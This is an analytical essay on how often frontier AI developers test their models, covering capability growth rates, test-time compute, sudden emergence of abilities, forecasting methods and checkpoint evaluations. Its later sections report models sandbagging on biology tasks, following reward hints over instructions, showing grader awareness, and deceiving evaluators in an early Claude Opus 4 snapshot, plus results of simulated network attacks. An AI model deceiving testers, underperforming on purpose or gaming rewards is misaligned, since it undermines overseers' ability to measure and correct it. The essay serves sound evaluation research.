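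There are signs that progress has sped up further at Anthropic. METR investigated whether the company's own AI systems were speeding up its research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's capabilities had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, as measured by an internal version of the Epoch index. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's confidence interval for the speed-up as roughly 1.3 to 3.

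Across that range, the growth between evaluations on a fixed schedule varies widely. If baseline growth is ninefold a year and index points track the logarithm of effective compute, a speed-up of 1.3 produces about a 4x increase in six months. A speed-up of 2 produces 9x, and a speed-up of 3 produces 27x. The central estimate corresponds to the 81-fold year in Anthropic's policy, which is still a hypothetical.

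Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions, and it disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

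### Gains that need no retraining

So far the formula has assumed that a test shows everything the model can do on the day. A test that falls short adds to the overshoot. If e is the distance on the logarithmic scale between a model's real ability and its test result, the average becomes

average overshoot = g × (T/2 + L) + e.

One source of e is test-time compute, the amount of computation a model may use while it works on a task. Evaluators usually cap it by limiting the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, raised those caps and reported the results in *More compute, more capability*.

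On AISI's set of narrow hacking exercises, the best current models had an estimated time horizon of about 2 hours at 80% success with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. Giving the same models 50 million tokens raised the estimate to about 14 hours. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that horizons on these exercises doubled every 4.7 months. At that pace, the sevenfold gain from the larger budget equals about 13 months of progress. By comparison, a developer that tests every six months with a one-month delay overshoots a threshold by an average of only four months' growth because of its schedule. If the thresholds concern what an attacker could do with a large budget, testing with a budget that large would help more than testing every day.

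A low token cap affects long tasks most because they use the most tokens. One of AISI's simulated networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 2.5 million would have recorded a failure for every model and missed any jump in capability between them.

A larger budget does not help on every task. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The gains seem to be strongest on tasks, including hacking, where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack.

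Newer models also make better use of extra computation, so e grows over time. AISI found that the trend in time horizon among models released in the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A doubling time of 4.7 months gives 2.4-fold growth in six months. If that trend were also 60% steeper at the higher token limit, the growth would be about fourfold. A developer that keeps an old token limit so that results stay comparable may therefore report a steady jump between tests while the real jump increases.

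A model can become more dangerous after its evaluation without retraining, because falling prices let more users run it at budgets they could not afford when it was tested. A developer can anticipate this by testing at several budgets and checking whether the score is still rising at the largest one. If it is, the result is only a lower limit on the model's ability. AISI now tests at several budgets and is working on ways to predict results at large budgets from cheaper runs.

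### Do longer gaps between releases bring larger steps?

If capability accumulates steadily, models released after a long gap should show larger gains than models released after a short one. The Epoch Capabilities Index offers a common scale for checking. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and choose the values that best fit the known scores according to

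score = σ(α × (C − D)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The method can compare models that never took the same tests. Ho and colleagues found that capability on this scale rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of METR's time horizon, with a fit of 0.85, where 1 is perfect. Each additional point therefore multiplies task length by roughly the same factor, and g × T applies to the index directly.

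The table uses Epoch AI's dates and scores for models released up to July 2026. It covers Anthropic's Opus line and OpenAI's main general-purpose models, leaving out OpenAI's small, "Pro" and coding-only versions.

| Developer | Model | Release date | Days since previous | Index score | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | – | 142.7 | – |
| OpenAI | o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 120 | 147.1 | +4.4 |
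| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 113 | 150.0 | +2.9 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 13 Nov 2025 | 98 | 149.6 | −0.4 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 28 | 153.3 | +3.7 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | 84 | 156.5 | +3.2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr 2026 | 49 | 158.7 | +2.2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 Jul 2026 | 77 | 161.1 | +2.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | – | 143.0 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 75 | 144.4 | +1.4 |
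| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 111 | 150.0 | +5.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 73 | 155.0 | +5.0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | 70 | 155.9 | +1.0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 | 157.7 | +1.8 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 24 Jul 2026 | 57 | 161.6 | +3.9 |

At 14 points a year, a gap of 28 days should add about 1 point and a gap of 120 days about 4.6. The individual steps do not follow that pattern. GPT-5.2 gained 3.7 points after only 28 days, while GPT-5.1 scored slightly below its predecessor after 98 days. Across all thirteen steps, the correlation between the length of the gap and the size of the step is 0.17, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. With so few steps, it would have to exceed about 0.55 to be clearly distinguishable from chance. The correlation is close to zero for OpenAI and 0.55 for Anthropic,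 but Anthropic's falls to 0.08 without the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5.

Growth is steadier over longer stretches. OpenAI's models gained 11.5 points a year from o1 to GPT-5, 11.3 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 and 13.2 from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Opus models gained 13.6 points a year from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and 15.3 from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8. Each stretch lasted four to eight months. Elapsed time therefore predicts capability gains fairly well over half a year, but poorly from one release to the next.

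A company that tested only at these releases would have tested fairly often, every 81 days on average at OpenAI and every 71 at Anthropic. Capability rose by an average of 2.6 points between releases at OpenAI and 3.1 at Anthropic. At the current trend, it would rise by 7 points between tests held every six months.

The choice of models affects the result. Adding GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model from February 2026, would split the step from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 into a gain of 2.9 points after 56 days and another 0.3 points 28 days later. Claude Fable 5, from a separate Anthropic line, came out 12 days after Opus 4.8 and scored 4.8 points higher, a gain equivalent to four months of progress. The two models must have been in development at the same time, so the 12 days between their releases don't measure how long the improvement took.

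OpenAI provided a similar case in September 2026. *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol scored 4 points higher on Artificial Analysis' own benchmark index than GPT-6 Sol, which was released a week earlier. GPT-6 Sol had scored only 1 point higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, which was about eleven weeks older.

### Why the steps are hard to read

Part of the scatter is measurement error. Epoch gives most scores a 90% interval of roughly two points either way, and the steps are hardly larger than that. GPT-5 has no interval because its score of 150 helps define the scale. The intervals overlap in seven of the eleven pairs in the table that don't include GPT-5.

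Companies also choose their release dates. If a lab releases a model whenever it is clearly better than the last one, every capability step will be about the same size, and the time between releases will vary with the speed of research. Step size and time would then be uncorrelated, even though capability grew between every pair of releases. The weak correlation is therefore poor evidence that time doesn't matter. A strong correlation couldn't show that waiting causes larger steps either, because a lab may wait longer when it is working on something more ambitious.

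The measured size of a step also depends on the index used. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in early September 2026, scored 166 on a later edition of the Epoch index, 4 points above GPT-5.6 Sol. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the two models tied at 61 on the general index, and Astra led by 2 points on the coding index. By the end of the month, Artificial Analysis' comparisons with GPT-6.1 Sol implied that Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by 6 points on the general index. The names of the two models were the same, so the index, its settings or the measurements must have changed.

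A single overall score can also hide where a model improved. Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics sub-index but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test set.

Tests that models have nearly solved understate the latest gains in capability. In the formula used by Ho and colleagues, a gain in capability moves a score most at 50%, and only about one-thirteenth as much at 98%. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. A stronger successor could at best tie the ExploitBench score, so the measured jump would be zero even if the model had become much more dangerous.

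METR has had the same difficulty with time horizons. The estimated horizon rose 2.4-fold, from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about twelve for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. A 131-day doubling time would have predicted a rise of about 1.5-fold. But Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The lower end would mean almost no progress, and the upper end a thirteenfold jump.

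The uncertainty is so large because METR has few long tasks. In January 2026, it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had timed humans on only 5 of them. With so few tasks, small choices in the analysis affect the estimates more. In March, METR said that correcting one mistake in its statistical model had lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones.

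METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A model with a 12-hour horizon would reach 16 hours in less than half a doubling, or about two months at the 131-day rate. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. A developer whose model has reached the 16-hour limit learns little from testing more often until the developer has harder tests.

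## Whether abilities appear suddenly between two tests

When tests are far apart, a developer can still roughly predict an ability that grows smoothly from its past scores, and can test early if the forecast nears a danger threshold. Past scores don't predict an abrupt jump, so the developer can miss one even when tests are close together.

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether abilities appear suddenly, often without separating two kinds of suddenness. In the first, a finished large model can do something that finished smaller models could not, which makes it hard to predict a developer's next model from its earlier ones. In the second, a checkpoint can do something that the previous checkpoint in the same training run could not, which matters for how often to test during training. An ability that first appears in a larger model may still have developed gradually during that model's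 training.

### Abilities that only large models had

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) framed the debate. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones (as summarized in the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025). Wei and colleagues examined five families of language models, including GPT-3 and PaLM, and listed 137 such abilities.

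Three-digit addition is a typical case. Berti and colleagues cite results from Ganguli and colleagues (2022) in which a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) got 1% of sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Meanwhile, the models' loss, which measures how badly they predict text, fell steadily with size.

But the largest of these models had more than thirteen times as many parameters as the next largest, so accuracy could have risen gradually between those two sizes without anyone seeing it. Testing rarely over time can miss gradual change in the same way.

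### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the choice of metric. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is p²⁰.

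| Accuracy per token | Average wrong tokens per answer | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

If a model's accuracy per token rises from 0.90 to 0.99, its chance of getting every token of a 20-token answer right rises almost sevenfold, assuming errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of tokens that would have to change to correct each answer, and found that performance improved more smoothly with model size. They also pointed out that small tests hide early progress. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will get nothing right on a 100-question test about a third of the time.

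Berti and colleagues think this critique goes too far. They argue that counting wrong tokens can understate an error. If a model answers 2724 to a sum whose answer is 9724, only one token is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. They also object to the rule Schaeffer and colleagues used to decide which results counted as emergent, which divided the range of scores by the median difference between consecutive scores and required a result above 100. Four successively larger models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would reach only 8.5, so their improvement would not count as emergent. Wei and colleagues had already found a few tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation, where scores jumped even with partial credit.

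Scores on broad benchmarks seem to change more smoothly with model size than scores on narrow tasks. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the twelve showed a sharp transition with size, although some scores rose and fell in waves. The choice of metric therefore explains many reported jumps, but on some narrow tasks the jumps remain even with a finer metric.

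Developers can also use the metric effect to predict a steep rise in the all-or-nothing score by tracking the error per token, which changes steadily. If that error halves from one test to the next, from 20% to 10% to 5%, a developer can expect 2.5% next time. The all-or-nothing score would then rise from 36% to about 60%. Hu and colleagues (2023), whose work Berti and colleagues also cover, did something similar by sampling answers until a model succeeded, which lets testers measure very low success rates. They tried it only on models of up to 2.4 billion parameters.

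### When only a complete success is dangerous

Partial credit can mislead a safety team, because the danger may depend on completing every step. An intruder who needs 20 successful steps to take over a network may gain little from the first 19. When a threshold is defined by a completed attack, the all-or-nothing score measures the relevant ability, and a steep rise in the score reflects a real increase in that ability. In the example above, a model's chance of success could go from 12% to 82% between two tests while its skill at each step improved only modestly.

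*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to reinforcement learning. A model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time completes all five in about 0.24% of attempts. If training raises each step to 70%, it completes all five in about 17% of attempts. A tester who gave the weaker model 128 attempts would have about a 73% chance of seeing no successes, and might then conclude that the model lacked the ability.

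Wang and colleagues trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on single operations in four algebraic systems, then tested them on problems of two to five operations. The success rate on whole problems correlated with the product of the success rates on their steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. The experiment included no dangerous tasks, but it supports testing individual steps as well as whole tasks.

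Multiplying the success rates of single steps gives only a rough estimate of how often a real attack would succeed. An AI agent that notices a failed step and tries again will succeed more often than the estimate, while a defender who reacts to the first mistake will lower the success rate. So testers still need to run complete attempts, even if testing single steps gives them earlier warning.

### The same training recipe can succeed or fail

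Most studies of model size train one model at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. In one task, models trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the 200 runs split into a cluster that mostly succeeded and a cluster that mostly failed.

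The share of successful runs grew gradually with model size, but a researcher with only one run per size could easily see a sudden jump. Suppose 30% of small models and 70% of large ones learn a task. If the researcher trains one of each, there is a 49% chance that the small model fails and the large one succeeds, and a 9% chance of the reverse.

The runs still split into clusters when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure based on the model's largest error on any token. They also found one truly abrupt change. No model learned the task below a certain depth or width, but some runs did very well just above it. Most runs still failed there, so a researcher with a single run would probably have overestimated the minimum size.

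Evidence from language models is weaker. Zhao and colleagues made 80 copies of a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, reset the final layers of each, and trained them on data that included 10% questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. One group of copies scored near 0%, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from random guessing. The groups differed mainly in whether the copies had learned to answer in the required format. All 80 copies of a model three times as large learned the format.

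So a developer who repeats a successful training recipe may not get the same results. Test results from one model are weaker evidence about another model of the same design than they seem, particularly for an ability that models of that size only sometimes learn.

### Sudden gains during one training run

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) built on this result by studying when in training an ability appears. They followed Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size using different random seeds. In the main task, the model read a string of text, then the same string without its last token, which it had to supply.

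Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied between seeds. The probability that a model assigned to the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Because this probability is continuous, all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the jump.

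Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of its 143,000-step training run, so the change took less than 1% of training. A developer that tested 100 times during such a run would still see the ability appear between two tests.

Baherwani and colleagues traced the jumps to attention heads, the parts of a model that select which earlier tokens to draw on. They recorded the attention patterns at the first checkpoint with the ability and imposed them on the checkpoint just before it. Changing up to 16 heads recovered most of the difference in performance. The earlier checkpoint could already do most of the necessary processing but did not attend to the right tokens. A model that fails a test may therefore need only a small change to pass it.

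They found the same pattern in three other tasks, including continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people a sentence refers to. But they tracked individual examples, and the model's success came abruptly at different times for different examples of the same task. A score averaged over many examples would therefore rise more gradually than the model's success on any one of them. This helps explain how a broad capability index can grow steadily while particular abilities appear abruptly.

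The models in this study were tiny by current standards, and Baherwani and colleagues call the abilities relatively elementary. Berti and colleagues report some evidence from larger models, in a study by Du and colleagues (2024) that followed models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training. On several benchmarks, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, scores stayed near chance until the training loss fell below a certain value, and then rose sharply. That value was much the same for all three sizes, and the jump remained on the two benchmarks that Du and colleagues rescored with continuous measures.

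This pattern doesn't always hold, so developers can't rely on the loss to tell them when to test. Elhady and colleagues (2025), whose work is also in the survey, further trained two versions of a Llama 2 model to improve its Basque, one on Basque alone and one on Basque mixed with English. Both ended up predicting Basque text almost equally well, but the mixed version gained eight points on a set of downstream tests between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other never made a similar gain.

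### Signals that come before the ability

A more specific signal may work better than loss. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. Models can do this only after some of their attention heads have learned to look at the previous token. Researchers can measure this precursor inside the model before induction appears.

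Howe first examined five sets of public Pythia checkpoints. On four of them, the precursor gave earlier warning than the best possible loss threshold, which Howe chose after seeing the results. The warning did not come after the ability in any of the five sets. But all five used the same batch size and text length, and the models acquired induction at about the same point in training. Howe could therefore use them to show that the precursor comes first, but not to test whether it can predict differences between runs.

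To test whether the precursor could predict induction, Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their seeds. The precursor appeared a median of 975 steps before induction, or about 15% of training. Loss ranked the runs equally well by when they would acquire induction (both signals had a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is a perfect match), but its median warning was only 50 steps, which left little time to act on it as a forecast. Howe then fixed the prediction rule before trying it on new runs. The predicted window contained the moment induction appeared in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language.

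Howe also published the predictions that failed:

- On the Pythia checkpoints, the precursor led by more than Howe had predicted, and loss gave better warning than Howe had predicted.
- Howe had planned to compare signals only by how well they ranked the runs. Loss tied on that measure, which took no account of how early a warning came.
- Howe expected the precursor to form even in training data without repetition, where induction has nothing to work on. It did not, so those runs were an easier test for false alarms than intended.
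- A fixed gap of 975 steps stopped working when training settings changed. Halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, made the gap 2.3 times as long.
- In earlier experiments on other small networks, one signal seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, then raised false alarms when Howe tried to confirm it.

Howe also designed an artificial language to defeat the rule, in which looking at the previous token was useful in itself. There the precursor raised a false alarm in all ten runs where the model could not acquire induction. When the rule also required an early change in the model's behaviour, the false alarms disappeared and the median warning was 1,900 steps.

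Howe's revised rule expresses the warning as a proportion of the time an ability takes to emerge. Across 80 runs, the signal appeared at a median of 84% of that time. If the signal appeared on day 50 of a training run, the ability would follow around day 59 or 60, and the range Howe used for new predictions would run from about day 56 to day 68. A developer could use that warning if they checked weekly, but might miss it if they checked monthly.

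This is an illustration, because Howe does not consider the method established for frontier models. Nobody knows the precursors of most dangerous abilities. Howe could measure false alarms only by training models that could not learn induction, and frontier developers have no such comparison runs. The study does give developers a standard for judging early-warning signals, based on how far ahead of an ability they appear and how often they are wrong.

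### Forecasting the scores of AI agents

Forecasters can also work with benchmark scores alone. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues compared six ways to predict these scores from a model's release date or training compute. They tested each method on 38 models, fitting it to older ones and predicting the scores of newer ones. The method they chose first predicts a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models, then converts that rating into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve.

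The typical error was 9.5 percentage points. A slightly more accurate method, with an error of 8.2 points, needed scores unavailable for many frontier models. Going from training compute to the Arena rating gave an error of almost 20 points. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the method works over a longer gap.

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores for January 2026 on three tests of AI agents. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, they expected 54% with weak elicitation and 87% with strong elicitation. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, they expected 55% with weak elicitation and 66% with strong. On RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering and gives human experts a score of 1, they expected 0.73 with weak elicitation.

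The software forecast was somewhat too high. Anthropic reported 80.9% on SWE-Bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about six points below the forecast for strong elicitation and within the method's typical error. The hacking forecast looks too low. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, solved 76.5% of Cybench challenges given ten attempts at each. Extra attempts raise a score, so the comparison isn't exact, but the model passed the forecast for strong elicitation more than three months early. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it ignored models that spend more computation on each answer.

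Elicitation changed scores by more than the typical forecasting error. Pimpale and colleagues got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about 33% on SWE-Bench Verified with their own simple software, while the best public system using the same model scored 62.2%. A developer that forecasts from weakly elicited scores could predict the next such score well and still badly underestimate what the model can do.

Dates were harder to predict than scores. The forecasters' best guess for reaching 90% on SWE-Bench Verified with strong elicitation was March 2026, but their 95% interval ran from October 2025 to September 2027. The interval for reaching expert level on RE-Bench ran from August 2025 to May 2033. Neither range is narrow enough to justify skipping a test that is due in six months. The method also assumes that progress follows a smooth curve, so it cannot predict an ability that earlier scores showed no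 sign of.

Other methods use smaller models to predict when an ability will appear in larger ones. Berti and colleagues report that Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on a task to predict when larger models could do it without fine-tuning. Their predictions extended to at most a fourfold increase in scale. That is about the increase that Anthropic's former 4x trigger allowed between full assessments, though the trigger measured effective compute, which also counts better algorithms.

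### From small models to frontier reinforcement learning

Much of the evidence for sudden gains comes from small models learning to predict text. Recent frontier models owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning, where average scores can be quite predictable. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted the curve

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M/C)ᴮ),

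where R is the share of correct answers after training compute C, R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. M is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B sets the steepness. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours, the equivalent of one specialised chip running for about eleven years. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second.

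This forecast covered a doubling of compute and predicted the average result on 1,000 mathematics problems similar to those in the training set. Khatri and colleagues also had to leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours to get stable fits. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested such forecasts on several kinds of task and found that their reliability depended on the training data and the ability being measured.

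Particular skills can still stall and jump. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for multiplying numbers correctly. When the training problems covered every length from three to nine digits, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model improved steadily, and each length became learnable soon after the one before. When the training set included only three-, six- and nine-digit problems, the model hit long plateaus, and its score on the hardest problems stayed at zero throughout the 1,000 training steps.

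An ability can appear suddenly because a model gets no useful reward in training from problems it never solves. Success on slightly easier problems brings harder ones within reach, but a wide gap in difficulty delays this. A mathematical analysis predicts that a skill beyond such a gap stays flat for a long time and then improves rapidly. A developer that trains on a broad mix of difficulty levels may therefore see smoother progress than one that trains on a few widely separated levels. When a score is flat and near zero, a tester cannot tell from the score alone whether the model is close to gaining the skill.

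Repeated sampling can sometimes settle that question. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that training mostly strengthens ways of reasoning that are already dominant early in training. Where this is true, a developer can find much of the gain from further training in advance by sampling the model many times.

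Sampling a model many times before further training does not always reveal what it will be able to do afterward. Cheng and colleagues compared a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. In 12.7% of its answers, the trained model used an approach that had not appeared in any of the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Some of those approaches may have been rare rather than new. But on a planning task called BoxNet, training also raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%, so even heavy sampling of the original model would have understated the trained model's ability.

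In the same study, identical mathematics training moved the performance of Qwen and Gemma models in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. Developers seldom train a model to be dangerous, so a dangerous ability is likely to be a side effect of training on something else. Even smooth progress on the training tasks is therefore a poor basis for forecasting dangerous abilities.

Model size could make frontier training either more or less predictable than these experiments. Zhao et al. and Baherwani et al. both found that larger models learned a given skill more reliably, so frontier models should learn the elementary abilities in those studies predictably. But a frontier model is also learning much harder skills, and some of those may be as uncertain for it as copying a string was for a model with 14 million parameters. Checking this would require training the same frontier model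 dozens of times, which would cost far too much. Tests of successive checkpoints in a single frontier run can show whether an ability rose abruptly in that run, but not whether it would in another run.

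## What tests of intermediate checkpoints have found

Frontier developers test unfinished copies of their models during training, but they publish few of the results. Some published tests measure capabilities, such as breaking into a computer network, and these mostly accumulate during training. Others measure dispositions, such as whether a model tends to cheat, deceive people or behave differently when it recognises a test. A disposition can appear during training and fade before the next evaluation, so two widely spaced tests may both miss it.

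### How developers test an unfinished model

According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic evaluates several checkpoints, which it calls snapshots. The two products share the same weights, but Fable 5, the public version, has extra safeguards against misuse in areas such as biology and hacking. Anthropic judges how dangerous the model is from both the release candidates' scores and the trend across training. Unless it notes otherwise, the scores it publishes come from the final snapshot.

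For some tests, staff use a "helpful-only" copy, which lacks the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Even a helpful-only copy may hold back. The one for Mythos 5 sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on biology tasks, though Anthropic thinks this happened too rarely to affect its conclusions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that a helpful-only variant did better than Claude Opus 5 but slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1 on a test of covert influence campaigns.

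A developer can run an automated set of questions on every snapshot, but trials with people are harder to repeat because they take far more effort. One of the biological trials for Mythos 5 involved five teams of three people. A chemical trial compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. In a third exercise, six biologists each spent 16 hours working with an expert in using language models.

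Anthropic ran that last exercise, along with its automated tests related to novel weapons, on the final model. It used an earlier helpful-only snapshot for its expert testing, its trials of how much the model helps people, and its automated tests on known biological weapons. Anthropic did not directly compare the two versions but expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar. If later training added to those capabilities, the human trials understated what the released model could do. Anthropic could have checked this with fairly little extra work by running the automated tests for known weapons on both versions.

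An unfinished model can also score below its underlying ability if it does not yet follow instructions well, use the testers' tools or give answers in the format the scoring software requires. Problems with answer format held back many of the small Qwen models that Zhao and colleagues trained. Testers can give a checkpoint some extra training before the test, but the scores are comparable only if they treat every checkpoint the same way.

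Few public results cover unfinished copies of frontier developers' models:

| Model | What testers measured | Copies tested | Difference from the released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Deception and sabotage | One early snapshot | Anthropic corrected the main fault later |
| OpenAI o3 (2025) | Following a hint about reward instead of instructions | Early and late in reinforcement learning, and the released model | The late copy did this more often |
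| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Attacks on simulated networks | An earlier and a newer checkpoint | The newer copy succeeded twice as often on one network |
| Claude Mythos 5 (2026) | Help with chemical and biological weapons | An earlier helpful-only snapshot for many of the tests | No direct comparison |
| Claude Mythos 5 (2026) | Awareness of graders | Several snapshots of a related version | Unknown, though awareness rose during training |
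| A small Google training run (reported 2026) | Shortcuts taken without mention | The start and end of the run | No released model came from this run |

### Hacking ability in two versions of one model

Only the Mythos Preview results compare a dangerous capability at two points in a frontier model's development. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and gave access to a limited group of partners. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up from earlier frontier models.

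AISI later tested a newer checkpoint on two undefended simulated networks, where the model starts with a foothold inside. It completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a corporate network, in 6 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had managed 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer checkpoint also solved "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reported that no model, including the earlier Mythos version, had solved it before.

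The difference between three and six successes is weak evidence by itself. If both versions were equally able, the newer one would still come out at least that far ahead by chance about 18% of the time. But a separate measurement also found a large gain. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* put the April version of Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. GPT-5.5, which came out about two weeks later, was only two to three months ahead, and an early internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5. The difference between the two Mythos versions therefore equals roughly four months of progress at the usual pace.

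Some published benchmark results came from the early checkpoint, which Epoch AI thinks helps explain why some people saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Their conclusion fit that checkpoint but not the later model that Anthropic's partners were using. A checkpoint test is therefore a poor substitute for a test at release if much training follows it.

Two measurements cannot show whether the gain built up steadily or came within a few days of training. That would take a series of scores on the same dangerous task from one frontier run, and very little data of this kind is public. Anthropic uses such trends in its own assessments, so it has at least some of this data. Without it, outsiders cannot work out how often a developer would have to test to keep unexamined growth in hacking ability below a given level.

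### Dispositions that peak before release

In 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, to examine an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage. Apollo found so much deception that it advised against deploying that version. Anthropic attributed most of the findings to a fault it had not yet corrected in the snapshot, which was too willing to obey harmful instructions in its system prompt (the standing instructions that a business or developer gives a model).

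The early test gave Anthropic time to fix the problem, but it was poor evidence about the released model. Testers who keep running into an obvious fault also have less chance to notice subtler ones. Repeating the tests on the corrected model would show whether anything else was wrong.

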